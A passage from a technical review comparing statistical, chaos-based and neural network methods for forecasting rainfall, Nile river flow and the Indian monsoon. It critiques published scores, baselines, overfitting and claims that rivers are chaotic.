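| k-nearest neighbours | 4.75 | 5.95 | 0% | 0% |
| M5 rules | 4.90 | 5.00 | 75% | 56% |
| M5 trees | 5.10 | 4.82 | 77% | 65% |
| Markov chain | 6.10 | 4.32 | not reported | not reported |

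Support vector regression was slightly ahead of the network in Europe, but the network had the best mean rank over all 42 cities (2.29). The Markov model came last in Europe and fourth in the US. It still had the lowest published error in 11 cities (Bilbao, Santiago and nine in the US).

### Mistakes in the published scores

These 11 wins appear to result from a mistake. To compare cities, Cramer and colleagues divided each RMSE by the average 31-day total in the test year. This divisor depends only on the city's weather, so it should be the same for every model. *Decomposition Genetic Programming*, a follow-up paper by Cramer, Kampouridis and Freitas on the same cities, reports the errors before division, so the divisors can be calculated.

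| | Dallas | Santiago | Las Vegas |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE, network | 125 mm | 91 mm | 8.6 mm |
| RMSE, Markov chain | 142 mm | 107 mm | 12.1 mm |
| Published score, network | 1.040 | 5.342 | 0.057 |
| Published score, Markov chain | 0.514 | 3.606 | 0.411 |
| Divisor, network | 120 mm | 17 mm | about 150 mm |
| Divisor, Markov chain | 275 mm | 30 mm | 29 mm |
| Long-term average 31-day rainfall | 76 mm | 147 mm | 9 mm |

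For Dallas, the errors of all six learning methods are divided by 120 mm, but the Markov model's error is divided by 275 mm, which makes it look less than half as large as it would with the same divisor. Before division, the network had a lower error than the Markov model in all 42 cities except Görlitz, Germany. The Markov model was not the best method in any city.

Some of the divisors also can't be averages. Las Vegas gets about 106 mm of rain a year, so it can't have averaged 150 mm every 31 days. Comparisons of the published scores between cities therefore mean little. This affects Cramer and colleagues' finding that errors were similar in Europe and the US, and their correlations between error and climate.

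The correlations have another problem. The data table lists Phoenix, a desert city, with 938 mm of rain a year and Portland, Oregon, with 189 mm, so the two rows are almost certainly swapped. The follow-up paper gives Phoenix much smaller errors than Portland, as expected from their climates, so the results are probably labeled correctly.

The daily scores may have the same fault as the 31-day scores. In Dallas, five learning methods scored between 1.59 and 1.66, while genetic programming scored 3.19. Such a large gap is unlikely when no method could predict daily rain well. The Markov model had the best mean rank on daily rain, but this result is unreliable.

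The training and test dates are also uncertain. Cramer and colleagues state that they trained on data from 2000 to 2009 and tested on 2010. Cramer's thesis has the same scores but gives 2005 to 2014 for training and 2015 for testing. In both versions, the test year comes after the training period.

### Did the network learn to forecast?

With the divisors removed, the Markov model's RMSE was 34% higher than the network's in the median city. The network's advantage depends, however, on how Cramer and colleagues turned the simulations into a forecast.

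They ran 10,000 simulations for each city and took "the median result", without explaining the term. They probably scored a single sequence, such as the one with the median error, because their plots and comments describe realistic wet and dry spells. The result cannot be the median for each day, which would always be zero in a city like the one in the example, where most simulations are dry on any given day.

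Using a single simulated sequence would put the Markov model at a large disadvantage. If simulated totals vary as much as real ones, the sequence's RMSE should be about 41% higher than that of the average of all the simulations, and the gap would be somewhat smaller if they vary a little less. That average is close to climatology, so climatology would have achieved about the same 34% advantage as the network, but the papers do not report climatology's error.

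The nearest-neighbour method forecast the same amount of rain all year (a forecast range of 0%), but its RMSE was still lower than the Markov model's in 29 of the 42 cities. A method can therefore beat the Markov model in this comparison without forecasting any changes in rainfall.

The network's forecasts did change, but not by much. When a forecast has the smallest possible squared error, the size of its swings shows how much it can explain. If its standard deviation is a fraction r of the observed one, then

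RMSE = √(1 − r²) × standard deviation of the observations

If the forecast range is a rough guide to r, a network with a range of 21% would reduce the RMSE by about 2% compared with a constant forecast, and one with a range of 34% would reduce it by about 6%. Part of this small gain would come from the seasonal cycle, which climatology also contains.

The narrow range of predictions is sensible for single-value forecasts of rain that is hard to predict, though Cramer and colleagues see it as a weakness to fix. The M5 methods covered much more of the observed range, but their errors were larger.

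The test also had less independent data than its size suggests. The methods made a new forecast every day of the test year, but the 31-day periods of two successive forecasts share 30 days, so the year contains only about 12 separate periods. Nearby cities also share much of their weather, and four of the 42 are in the Netherlands. The significance tests treat the cities as independent, so they probably make the differences between methods look more certain than they are.

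The follow-up paper also introduced a version of genetic programming with separate formulas for low, medium and high totals. This version had the lowest RMSE in 16 cities and an average RMSE about 8% below that of ordinary genetic programming. Its mean rank among the eight methods was 2.52, almost the same as the network's 2.55. The paper used the same single test year, so it can't show which method would do better in other years.

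For a fair comparison, the modeller would score the average of the simulations against the network and against climatology, over many test years.

### Using simulations to estimate risk

To price a rainfall contract, the seller needs the probability of a payout, which even a good forecast of the average does not give. Suppose that a contract pays out when a month has less than 40 mm of rain. If 1,500 of 10,000 simulated months have less than 40 mm, the estimated probability of a payout is 15%. A forecast of 91 mm does not provide this estimate, and reducing the simulations to one result loses it.

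To compare a network with the Markov model for this purpose, the network would need to forecast a probability distribution of rainfall totals, so that both could be compared using the continuous ranked probability score. Cramer's thesis goes some way towards this by running genetic programming many times and treating the spread of the forecasts as a distribution of possible rainfall. But the differences between formulas fitted to the same data show how much the search varies, which can be very different from how much the rain varies.

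The Markov model is a stochastic weather generator, a program that produces many plausible weather sequences. Engineers and crop scientists use these sequences to study floods, droughts and harvests. The sequences should have the right mix of wet days, long dry spells and extreme rainfall, but they do not need to match the weather on particular dates.

### Why Markov chains produce too few long dry spells

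In a first-order chain, the chance that a dry spell ends does not depend on how long it has lasted. In the example, that chance is 0.25 on both the second day and the thirtieth. The probability that a dry spell lasts at least 31 days is 0.75^30, or about 1 in 5,600. With about 61 dry spells a year, this would happen about once every 92 years.

If the daily chance that a dry spell ends falls to 0.10 after the tenth day, perhaps because a long spell signals settled weather, the average spell grows only from 4 to 4.3 days. But a spell of at least 31 days now happens about every two and a half years. Two models can therefore give similar average spell lengths but very different risks of drought.

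The record for Dallas shows the same problem. Dallas is dry on 79% of days and its wet spells last 1.9 days on average, which implies dry spells averaging about 7 days. Its longest dry spell in the data of Cramer and colleagues was 85 days. A chain with these averages and no seasons would produce one that long about once in 12,000 years. Seasonal probabilities would make such a spell more likely in the dry part of the year, but a first-order chain still could not make a spell more likely to continue as it grows longer.

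Doizé, Allard and colleagues (2026), in *A duration-augmented binary Markov chain for rainfall occurrence with long dry spells*, address this by making the chain count the days since the current spell began. The chance that the spell ends can then depend on its length. They fit a flexible distribution to the lengths of wet and dry spells, and calculate the daily chances from it:

chance of ending on day d = probability of a spell of exactly d days ÷ probability of a spell of at least d days

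They applied the model to about 200 stations in southern Europe, with records from 1945 to 2025. At Palermo in spring, the ordinary Markov chain greatly underestimated the probability of long dry spells, and the new model was much closer to the record. In summer the ordinary chain could be adequate. The new model assumes that the length of one spell does not affect the length of the next, so it would miss a season in which one long dry spell follows another.

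Higher-order Markov chains have limited benefit. A third-order chain uses only the previous three days, so once a dry spell has lasted three days, its daily chance of ending is constant, as in a first-order chain.

A generator can also go wrong when the climate changes between years. Hosseini and colleagues found that the share of wet days in Calgary varied from year to year, tended to be similar in neighbouring years, and seems to have risen over the past century. A chain with the same probabilities every year would miss these runs of wetter and drier years and, if its training period ended long ago, would simulate too few wet days now.

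### Neural weather generators

Neural networks can also generate weather sequences, and some keep the structure of the Markov model. In *Deep learning for stochastic precipitation generation* (Bird, Walker and colleagues, 2022), the network gives the probability that a day is wet and a mixture of distributions for the amount of rain. The computer then draws the day's rainfall at random, as it does with a Markov chain.

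Networks without a separate wet-or-dry step have trouble with dry days. *Generative weather for improved crop model simulations* (2024) describes a generator for a location where more than half of the recorded days had no rain. The generator drew rainfall from a continuous distribution, which almost never gives exactly zero, so dry days appeared only when the computer rounded tiny amounts down to zero. One remedy is to add a probability of rain for each day, as the first part of the Markov model does.

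Direct comparisons between neural and Markov generators have been limited in what they measure. *A modular framework for extreme weather generation* (2021) compared the two on daily rain in Boston from 1949 to 2010. The neural generator was a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces sequences and a second tries to distinguish them from real ones. The other generator used a Markov chain whose three states were dry, wet and extreme. The two performed similarly on a plot comparing the distributions of simulated and observed amounts. But such a plot ignores the order of the days, so it doesn't test whether a generator reproduces long dry spells.

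Short training sequences can also limit a neural generator. *A comparative study of stochastic and deep generative models* (2021) tested generators of rainfall at several sites at once. Because data were scarce, its adversarial network produced 32 days at a time to represent the monsoon. A single sequence therefore cannot contain a 40-day dry spell.

More recent work on wind has met similar difficulties. *Stochastic weather generators for high-frequency wind vector time series* (2026) used numerical and graphical checks to assess several neural generators trained on June data from one site, Lamont. The best generator reproduced many features of the wind, but not all. It missed some patterns that last several days because it linked each day to the previous one only through the previous day's last hour. To simulate extreme winds and realistic behaviour over many days, the study recommends training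 on a wider range of data, possibly from other sites or times of year.

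## Monthly flow of the Nile: a linear stochastic model, a chaos-based method and neural networks

The flow of a large river is easier to forecast a month ahead than rainfall, because water takes time to travel downstream. Water from the Blue Nile, which rises in Ethiopia, takes about 20 days to make the journey, and water from the White Nile, which drains Lake Victoria, can take more than 45 days. This month's flow at Aswan, in southern Egypt, therefore helps predict next month's, and dam operators can use it to plan water releases.

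Koutsoyiannis, Yao and Georgakakos (2008), in *Medium-range flow prediction for the Nile*, compared an analogue method from chaos theory, a linear stochastic model and neural networks for forecasting the river's monthly flow. A stochastic model treats part of the flow as random and gives a range of probable values. All the models used only past flow at Aswan, without rainfall or upstream measurements.

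The record covers 131 years, from August 1870 to July 2001. The researchers built the models on the first 78 years and tested them on the last 53. For the analogue method and the networks, they divided the 78 years into 52 years for training and 26 for validation. The linear model needed no validation period, so they fitted it to all 78 years.

### Rebuilding the state of a river from its past flows

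Next month's flow depends on things that the Aswan record does not contain, such as the water stored in lakes and soils upstream. Chaos theory offers a way around this if the system is deterministic, meaning that its present state fixes its future. A list of recent values of one variable can then stand in for the full state, under conditions given by a theorem of the mathematician Floris Takens. This method is called embedding, and the number of values in the list is the embedding dimension.

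An invented series shows why one value is not enough:

2, 5, 9, 5, 2, 5, 8, 4, 2, 6, 9, 5, 2, 5

The latest value is 5. Four earlier 5s in the series were followed by 9, 2, 8 and 2. The average of these next values, 5.25, is a poor forecast because it mixes cases in which the series was rising with cases in which it was falling.

With an embedding dimension of two, the current state is the pair (2, 5). The three nearest past states are (2, 5), (2, 5) and (2, 6). The next closest, (4, 2), is much further away. The values that followed the three nearest were 9, 8 and 9, so the forecast is their average, 8.7. The method has no weights to fit, and the modeller chooses only the embedding dimension and the number of neighbours.

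The embedding dimension has to be large enough to keep different states of the system apart. For example, if a system moves along a closed curve, the curve may cross itself when drawn on a flat page, and the state at the crossing would have two different futures. In three dimensions the curve can pass over itself without touching. In general, it is enough for the embedding dimension to be more than twice the dimension of the attractor, which is the set of states the system moves among once it has settled down.

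A very long list makes close matches rare. If each state of the Nile included the same month in all 78 earlier years, the record would have no past states left for comparison.

Koutsoyiannis and colleagues chose the settings by trial on the validation period and kept three versions. A1 describes a state by the last 12 months and averages 11 neighbours. A2 uses 13 months and 24 neighbours. A3 uses only four values (the last two months, and the target month one and two years earlier) and 7 neighbours.

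### The linear stochastic model

The linear model forecasts each month's flow from the flows of the previous two months and of the same calendar month in each of the previous 78 years, 80 values in total. The forecast is a weighted sum of these values, as in regression, but the modellers calculated the weights from correlations between months instead of fitting them one by one.

A version with only the last two months shows how this works. In the 78 years used to build the models, August flow had a correlation of 0.71 with July flow and 0.26 with June flow, and July and June had a correlation of 0.65. If every flow is measured in standard deviations from its monthly average, the best weights for August are

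July: (0.71 − 0.26 × 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65²) = 0.94

June: (0.26 − 0.71 × 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65²) = −0.35

August flow averages 19.4 cubic kilometres (km³) with a standard deviation of 4.6 km³. If July is one standard deviation above average and June is average, the forecast for August is 19.4 + 0.94 × 4.6 = 23.7 km³. Because June's weight is negative, a high July raises the forecast less if June was also high. By the same correlations, about 43% of the variance is unexplained, so the actual flow should fall between about 19 and 29 km³ nine times in ten.

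The 78 earlier years are included because of long-range dependence, the tendency of wet and dry years to cluster over long periods. The correlation between the Nile's annual flows is 0.35 both for consecutive years and for years two apart. In a model that uses only the previous year's flow, the correlation for years two apart would be 0.35² = 0.12, and it would soon vanish at longer gaps. Hydrologists call the slow decline in correlation the Hurst phenomenon, which they discovered in records of the Nile.

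The 78-year record is too short to estimate all the correlations among 80 past flows directly. The model needs 1,872 correlations between the recent months and the older years, but the record contains only 936 monthly flows. Koutsoyiannis and colleagues instead estimated two correlations for each calendar month and two for the annual flows. They filled in the rest by the principle of maximum entropy, choosing the values that assume the least additional structure. The model therefore has 960 weights, 80 for each calendar month, but only 26 estimated correlations.

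They also made three versions of this model. S1 is the full version, which first transforms the flows of the drier months to make their distribution more symmetrical. S2 omits the transformation. S3 is a standard model that uses only the last two months.

### The neural networks

Before training the networks, the researchers subtracted each month's average flow and divided by that month's standard deviation, so the networks did not have to learn the seasonal cycle. The researchers tried up to 15 inputs and one or two hidden layers of up to 15 nodes each, and used early stopping on the validation period for every network.

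They then kept three networks with different compromises between training and validation error. The table gives their coefficients of efficiency with the seasonal cycle removed. The number of weights includes the constants, assuming one for each node.

| Network | Inputs | Nodes in the two hidden layers | Weights | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 5 | 2 + 2 | 21 | 0.749 | 0.435 | 0.583 |
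| C3 | 4 | 4 + 2 | 33 | 0.794 | 0.438 | 0.472 |
| C2 | 14 | 11 + 11 | 309 | 0.842 | 0.277 | 0.280 |

The ranking in the test years is the reverse of the ranking in training. The largest network had about two months of training data per weight, and the smallest had about 30. Early stopping did not prevent the largest network from overfitting, but its low validation score was a clear sign of the problem.

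The validation scores make the forecasts look worse than they are. C1's average squared error was smaller in the validation period (0.241) than in the training period (0.289), yet its efficiency fell from 0.749 to 0.435 because the flow varied much less from its seasonal average in the validation years. Efficiency depends on the error divided by the variance of the observations, and the published figures imply a variance of about 0.43 in the validation period against 1.15 in training. The same error therefore lowers the efficiency far more when the flow varies less.

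### Scores in the test years

The next table gives the test scores of all the models. The middle column compares the logarithms of forecast and observed flow, so a 20% error counts equally in a dry month and a flood month. The last column removes the seasonal cycle by expressing each flow in standard deviations from the average for its calendar month.

| Model | Flow | Logarithm of flow | Season removed |
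|---|---|---|---|
| S1, linear, full version | 0.911 | 0.904 | 0.673 |
| S2, linear, no transformation | 0.907 | 0.899 | 0.675 |
| S3, linear, last two months only | 0.884 | 0.884 | 0.624 |
| C1, smallest network | 0.888 | 0.878 | 0.583 |
| C3, middle network | 0.859 | 0.849 | 0.472 |
| C2, largest network | 0.775 | 0.791 | 0.280 |
| A3, analogue, 4 values | 0.879 | 0.851 | 0.490 |
| A2, analogue, 13 months | 0.847 | 0.623 | −0.126 |
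| A1, analogue, 12 months | 0.840 | 0.613 | −0.145 |
| Persistence | 0.327 | 0.463 | −0.237 |

In the first column, the linear model (0.911), the best network (0.888) and the best analogue model (0.879) are close together and far above persistence. Koutsoyiannis and colleagues used persistence as their benchmark, but it is a very weak benchmark for a river with strong seasons. Flow averages 5 km³ in July and 19 km³ in August, so persistence underestimates August flow by 14 km³ on average.

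Climatology is a much stronger baseline, and the study does not report its score. A rough value follows from the published monthly averages and standard deviations for the 78 years. The differences between the monthly averages contribute a variance of about 51.6, and the variation around those averages contributes about 5.8 more:

efficiency of climatology = 51.6 ÷ (51.6 + 5.8) = 0.90

The best network scored 0.888 in the test years, so on this measure it looks no better than predicting the average flow for each calendar month. The comparison is only approximate, because the two scores come from different years and the monthly averages would do worse if the average flow had changed.

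With the seasonal cycle removed, the baseline is close to climatology and the differences between the models are easier to see. The linear model scores 0.673, the best network 0.583 and the best analogue model 0.490, so all three learned something beyond the seasonal cycle. The linear model's squared error is 22% lower than the best network's, and its RMSE is about 11% lower.

A fairer version of persistence would carry forward the anomaly instead of the flow. If July is one standard deviation above average, it would forecast that August will be too. On data with the season removed, this forecast has an efficiency of 2r − 1, where r is the correlation between successive months. The average correlation over the 78 years was 0.86, so the efficiency would be 0.72. The study does not include this baseline. It would probably have scored lower than 0.72 in the test years, but it could still have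 been competitive with the network.

The test years seem to have been harder for every model to forecast. With the season removed, a regression on the previous month alone would have explained about 75% of the variance in the first 78 years. In the test years, S3 explained only 62% using the previous two months.

### Why analogue model A1 failed

Model A1 scored 0.840 on the flows themselves but −0.145 with the season removed, which is worse than a constant forecast. Its validation score of 0.959 was the highest of the three analogue models but is weak evidence of skill. Climatology would have scored about 0.95 in the validation period if all months varied as little then as the variance of 0.43 suggests.

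The method's distance measure probably explains much of the failure. It compared flows in km³, so the flood months dominated. The standard deviation of flow is 4.6 km³ in August but only 0.6 km³ in May. When two states cover the same 12 calendar months, August, September and October account on average for about 77% of the squared distance between them. To forecast May, the method therefore mostly selected years with a similar flood the previous summer, although April's flow has a correlation of 0.93 with May's. Model A3 gave the last two months more influence and did much better in the dry season. Dividing each month's flow by its standard deviation, as the researchers did for the networks, might also have helped.

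The number of neighbours also matters. The training period has only 52 states for each calendar month, so A2, which averages 24 neighbours, uses almost half the comparable years. Its forecasts therefore cannot differ much from the average of the training period.

### Was the comparison fair?

Koutsoyiannis and colleagues kept the test years out of all fitting, which makes the comparison stronger than most of those in the previous sections. But the linear model had two advantages. It was fitted to 78 years of data, while the networks learned their weights from 52. It also used the most recent 78 years of flows for each forecast, so its forecast for 1990 used flows from the 1980s.

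The analogue method searched only the 52 training years, which ended in July 1922, so for a forecast in 2000, even the most recent flows it could use were 78 years old. The modellers could have added each month to the search once it had passed, as a forecaster in Aswan would, without using any future flow. If the average flow changed over the century, searching only the training years probably made the analogue method's forecasts considerably worse.

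The choice of the best network and analogue model works in the other direction, because C1 and A3 are the best of their kind on the test years, which a forecaster in 1948 could not have known. Based on the validation scores, the forecaster would have chosen C3 by a tiny margin, and A1 if judging by the flows themselves. They scored 0.859 and 0.840 in the test years, well below the linear model. S1 and S2 performed almost identically, so the choice between them hardly mattered.

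A plot of December flow against November flow helps explain the result, as the points scatter around an almost straight line. When the real relationship is a straight line plus random variation, a network's ability to fit curves brings no benefit, and its extra weights make overfitting more likely. The long memory brought a moderate gain. Adding the 78 earlier years and the transformation raised the score from 0.624 to 0.673, a 13% reduction in squared error.

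Only the linear model could also produce realistic artificial records, as the weather generators in the previous section do. When the researchers fed the analogue model's forecasts back into it, the series soon repeated the same cycle every year. Small neural networks did the same, while those with more than about 15 to 20 inner nodes gave irregular series that did not resemble the Nile's flow.

### A good forecast is not proof of chaos

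The analogue method comes from chaos theory, so some hydrologists have treated its success as evidence that rivers are chaotic, meaning that a few variables linked by fixed rules produce irregular behaviour that is very sensitive to the starting state. Sivakumar made this argument in *Evidence of Low-dimensional Determinism in River Flow Dynamics*, based on a review of published forecasts for rivers in Europe, Asia and the Americas. The correlations between observed flow and forecasts made one day or one month ahead were mostly above 0.90.

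Sivakumar proposed several tests for determinism and chaos. High prediction accuracy suggests determinism, as does accuracy that peaks at a small embedding dimension, which was three for the Chao Phraya river in Thailand. Accuracy that falls quickly at longer lead times points to chaos, as do predictions that are most accurate when they use few neighbours, typically less than 10% of the past states.

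Koutsoyiannis and colleagues checked the first test. They generated an artificial Nile record with their stochastic model, in which chance determines part of every flow, and applied the analogue method to it. The forecasts were about as accurate as for the real river, so high accuracy cannot show that a river is deterministic.

The other tests have similar weaknesses on a record such as the Nile's. Like a chaotic system, a random series in which each month depends on the previous two is easiest to forecast with a small embedding dimension, and its forecasts get worse with lead time, though perhaps less quickly. The 10% limit is easy to meet in a monthly record with strong seasons, because only one state in twelve, or 8%, comes from the same calendar month. A method that averaged all of those states would pass.

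High correlations for daily flow are also less impressive than they look, because flow changes little from one day to the next. Daily flow in the Pinios River in Greece has a correlation of 0.86 with the previous day's flow, so a persistence forecast, which repeats the previous day's flow, would have the same correlation. Sivakumar's review compares the chaos-based method with stochastic models and networks but gives no scores for persistence.

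### The dispute over chaos in rainfall and river records

Many of the original claims of chaos relied on a different measure, the correlation dimension. The analyst describes the state at each moment by a list of delayed values, as in the analogue method, and calculates the share of pairs of states that lie closer together than some distance ε. If halving ε halves the share, the states lie along something like a line, with dimension 1, and if it cuts the share to a quarter, they fill a surface, with dimension 2.

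The analyst then lengthens the list. The dimension keeps growing with the list if the values are random, because they fill whatever space is available, but it levels off for a chaotic system with few variables. *Evidence of chaos in the rainfall-runoff process* found such finite dimensions for rainfall and runoff at the Göta River in Sweden and took them as a sign of possible chaos. The dimension was about 7.8 for the share of rainfall that becomes runoff.

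Koutsoyiannis (2006), in *On the quest for chaotic attractors in hydrological processes*, argued that such results can come from the properties of rainfall records instead of chaos. One of his arguments uses the longest dry spell in 132 years of records from Athens, which lasted 130 days. If the last ten days of rainfall determined the next day's, then ten dry days would always be followed by another dry day, as they were during that spell, and it would never rain again. The list of past values used to predict the next day must therefore reach back over the whole 130 days. With values ten days apart, the list needs 13 or more entries, which implies an attractor with six or more dimensions, whereas some studies had reported only about one.

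This argument rules out a simple system whose state can be read from rainfall alone, but not a system with other variables, such as humidity, that keep changing while no rain falls.

The zeros also distort the calculation. If 20% of the values in a random series are zero, 4% of pairs consist of two zeros, which are exactly 0 apart. The share of close pairs therefore never falls below 4%, however small ε becomes, and the correlation dimension of single values is 0. In a test with 10,000 random values of this kind, an analyst who used a moderate ε would have found dimensions between 0.2 and 1.5 for lists of one to five values, which would make a random series look like simple chaos. Daily rainfall at Vakari, a wet place in western Greece where 60% of days were dry, gave the same kind of result, with an apparent dimension of no more than 1.5 even for lists of eight values.

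The records are also too short. Koutsoyiannis quotes two published formulas for the number of values needed. For an embedding dimension of m, one requires 42^m values and the other about 10^(2 + 0.4m). With m = 5, the first formula requires 130 million values and the second 10,000, or 27 years of daily data. With m = 10, the second requires a million, or about 2,700 years. Studies of rivers and rainfall have used embedding dimensions of up to 40.

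He then found no sign of chaos in any of the five real records he examined. The clearest case was hourly humidity in Athens, with 18,888 values and no zeros. For lists of one to four values, the dimension equalled the length of the list, as it does for random data. The evidence from the others was weaker. For daily flow in the Pinios and monthly rainfall in Athens, the records were long enough to estimate the dimension reliably only for single values.

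Researchers on the other side had already defended using short records. *Is correlation dimension a reliable indicator of low-dimensional chaos* (2002), which Sivakumar co-wrote, found that small samples did not lower the estimated dimension and that noise seemed to raise it slightly. On this view, a record is long enough if it represents the system's changes, regardless of how many values it contains. Sivakumar later acknowledged the measure's limitations and proposed the forecasting tests as more reliable.

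The defence addresses record length but not the zeros or skewed distributions. Koutsoyiannis showed that for very skewed random data, a low correlation dimension can be correct without indicating an attractor. The many small values cluster near zero, which lowers the dimension even when all values are independent. He also argues that a record should count as random until the analyst can reject that explanation, which was not possible in any of the cases he examined.

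Salas, Kim and colleagues (2005) also found conflicting results in the literature. In *Aggregation and sampling in deterministic chaos*, they studied whether summing values over time, or sampling them less often, affects the identification of chaos. This is relevant to monthly flows, each of which is a sum over about thirty days.

A river can be described as random and still obey the laws of physics. Koutsoyiannis compares it to a die, whose result depends on a few collisions with a table. The mechanics are well understood, but probabilities are still the most useful description. The dispute has little effect on forecasters, who can use the analogue method whether or not the river is chaotic.

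### Does the result hold for other rivers?

Sivakumar, Jayawardena and Fernando (2002), in *River Flow Forecasting*, forecast the daily flow of the Chao Phraya at Nakhon Sawan one and seven days ahead. The chaos-based method and the neural network both did reasonably well, but the chaos-based method was consistently better. On the Nile, by contrast, the best network had been slightly better than the best analogue model.

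Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that the chaos-based method did better because it fits each part of the range separately, using only nearby states, while a network fits one function to the whole range. They also mention the type of network and the choice of training data as possible reasons. For one day ahead, both methods worked best with three past values. For seven days ahead, the chaos-based method worked best with one value and the network with seven, and they think noise in the data may explain the difference.

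Other studies also favour nearest neighbours. Tongal (2013), in *Nonlinear forecasting of stream flows using a chaotic approach*, found that the method beat a neural network at forecasting the flow of the Kızılırmak River in Turkey. Yu and Haskins (2021), in *KNN, an Underestimated Model for Regional Rainfall Forecasting*, compared seven learning methods, including several deep networks, for forecasting the next hour's rainfall at Rochester, New York. Using 11 years of hourly weather data, they judged nearest neighbours the best.

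The amount of data may account for some of the difference from the Nile. A daily record of 52 years contains about 19,000 states, while the monthly Nile record gave the analogue method only 624, and the method finds closer matches when it has more states to search. But these studies also differ in their rivers, lead times, networks and test periods, so they cannot show which difference matters. Each study also compares only a few methods that its authors set up themselves, and a badly tuned network is easy to beat. Koutsoyiannis and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced versions of the analogue method or the networks might give the best forecasts elsewhere.

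A more reliable answer requires applying the same methods, with the same rules for choosing their settings, to hundreds of records. Artificial records help because the researcher knows the process that generated them and can calculate the lowest possible error. If that process is linear with random variation, no method can beat the correct linear model on average, and the comparison measures how much accuracy a network loses by having to learn the linear relationship from limited data. Real records are still necessary because artificial ones contain only the behaviour the researcher put into them.

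The Nile networks' large number of weights did the most damage in training, because all the networks were trained on a single record. Hydrologists now also train one network on hundreds of catchments, the areas that drain into each river. A hundred records as long as the Nile's training period would contain 62,400 months, about 200 for each weight of the largest Nile network instead of two. The true gain is smaller, since neighbouring rivers share much of their weather. The network also needs inputs such as rainfall, catchment area and slope to learn why the same storm produces a flood in one river and hardly any change in another.

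Time-series foundation models are large networks trained on many kinds of series, such as electricity use, sales and temperature. Forecasters can apply them to a new series without further training, which for a river like the Nile avoids fitting hundreds of weights to a few decades of flow. But like global weather models, they are harder to test fairly, because their training data may include the well-known Aswan record and its 53 test years.

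## India's summer monsoon: forecasts published before the season

India gets about three quarters of its yearly rain from June to September. The season's total, averaged over the country, is about 88 cm, with a standard deviation of roughly 10%. Because a small shortfall can damage harvests and the wider economy, the India Meteorological Department has issued seasonal forecasts since 1886. It based the first one on snow cover in the Himalayas.

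The models in the previous sections made hindcasts. Several monsoon forecasters also announced predictions before the season, and these can show whether good hindcasts were a reliable guide to how well they would forecast.

Forecasters usually give the season's total rainfall as a percentage of the long-term average. In that unit, a climatology forecast is always 100, and an RMSE of 5 points means 5% of average rainfall. A season is "normal" if its rainfall is within 10% of the average. *On forecasting the Indian summer monsoon* (Gadgil, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2002) counts 92 normal seasons, 21 droughts and 18 wet years from 1871 to 2001.

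### Sixteen predictors and 31 years

From 1988 to 2002 the department forecast the national total using 16 predictors, listed in Rajeevan's *Prediction of Indian summer monsoon* (2001). They include sea temperature off Peru in the current and previous years, snow cover over the Himalayas and Eurasia, and April air pressure in Argentina.

The department used them in two models. The parametric model counts how many predictors are favourable and indicates only whether the season will be wet or deficient. The power regression gives a number. In simplified form, with each predictor x rescaled, it is

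rainfall = c₀ + c₁ × x₁^p₁ + c₂ × x₂^p₂ + … + c₁₆ × x₁₆^p₁₆

The powers p let rainfall follow a curve as a predictor rises. The formula has 33 parameters (17 coefficients and 16 powers), and the modellers fitted it to 31 years of data. Gadgil and colleagues cite a warning by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz that a model with so many predictors can match the years it was fitted to and still make large errors in others.

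Ordinary linear regression shows how serious this is. If p predictors have no connection with rainfall, a regression on them still explains, on average, p ÷ (n − 1) of the variance in the n years used for fitting. With 16 predictors and 31 years, that is 16 ÷ 30, or 53%. In a new year, the expected squared error is

(n − 2) ÷ (n − p − 2)

times climatology's, if the predictors are normally distributed. This gives 29 ÷ 13 = 2.2, so the RMSE is about 50% larger than climatology's. With three useless predictors, the regression would explain only 10% of the variance by chance, and its RMSE in new years would be only 6% larger than climatology's.

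Some of the department's predictors were useful, but a good fit to 31 years of data could not show how useful. Gadgil and colleagues also report that a three-predictor linear regression published in 1995 performed as well as the 16-predictor model.

The India Meteorological Department forecast a normal season every year from 1989 to 2001, and all 13 seasons were normal. Always forecasting "normal" would have had the same success. That record made it easy to miss how weak the numerical forecasts were. Based on the forecasts and outcomes listed in the department's *Long range forecasts from 1989-2022*, their RMSE for 1989 to 2002 is 9.2 points, against 7.6 for climatology. This calculation uses the midpoint where the department gave a range.

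Members of the department later acknowledged in *New statistical models for long-range forecasting of southwest monsoon rainfall over India* (Rajeevan, Pai and colleagues, 2006) that the mean error of the 1988–2002 forecasts was larger than that of climatology.

### Networks fed with past rainfall

Some of the first neural networks for the monsoon used predictors like the department's. In *Prediction of all India summer monsoon rainfall using error-back-propagation neural networks* (1997), Venkatesan, Raskar and colleagues built networks with 2, 3 and 10 predictors, compared them with statistical models, and judged the networks a potent tool for prediction.

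Other networks used only past rainfall. Sahai, Soman and Satyan (2000), in *All India summer monsoon rainfall prediction using an artificial neural network*, gave their network 25 inputs, the rainfall totals for June, July, August, September and the whole season in each of the previous five years. They used data from 1871 to 1994 and concluded from their hindcasts that the network could serve as a forecasting tool.

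In 1996, Goswami and Srividya also used past rainfall as input. They found ordinary networks inadequate and designed a "cognitive network", which adds a second kind of summation to the usual weighted sums. Goswami reports in *Experimental forecasts of all-India Summer Monsoon Rainfall for 2002 and 2003* that it had significant skill in hindcasts covering more than 70 years.

These results are surprising because one year's monsoon is of very little use for predicting the next. Gadgil and colleagues note that the correlations between seasonal totals one to five years apart are not statistically significant. A linear regression on past totals would therefore forecast little more than the average.

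A network could do better if the relationship were nonlinear. For example, if dry years tended to follow both very wet and very dry ones, the linear correlation could be zero even though the previous year's rainfall would help predict the next. But such a network could easily overfit, because with 25 inputs and only four inner nodes it would have 109 parameters, and the record used by Sahai and colleagues provides 119 cases.

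Chattopadhyay, in *Multilayered feed forward Artificial Neural Network model*, took near-zero correlations as a sign that the relationships were highly nonlinear, but correlations would also be near zero if the years were independent. Chattopadhyay trained 19 networks on monthly rainfall from the previous summer and kept the one with the lowest error on the last 32 years. Chattopadhyay also used those 32 years to decide when to stop training, so they were a validation period, not a test period.

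Even with this advantage, only half of the chosen network's forecasts were within 20% of the observed rainfall. The standard deviation of summer rainfall is 10 to 16% of the average, depending on how much of India the series covers, so forecasting the average every year would come within 20% of the observed rainfall in roughly 80 to 95% of years.

A mistake in the scaling may have contributed. Chattopadhyay's formula for preparing the data adds 0.1, but the formula for converting forecasts back subtracts 0.2. Unless this is a misprint, the mismatch lowered every forecast by an eighth of the difference in rainfall between the wettest and driest years.

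### Goswami's forecasts for 1995 to 2003

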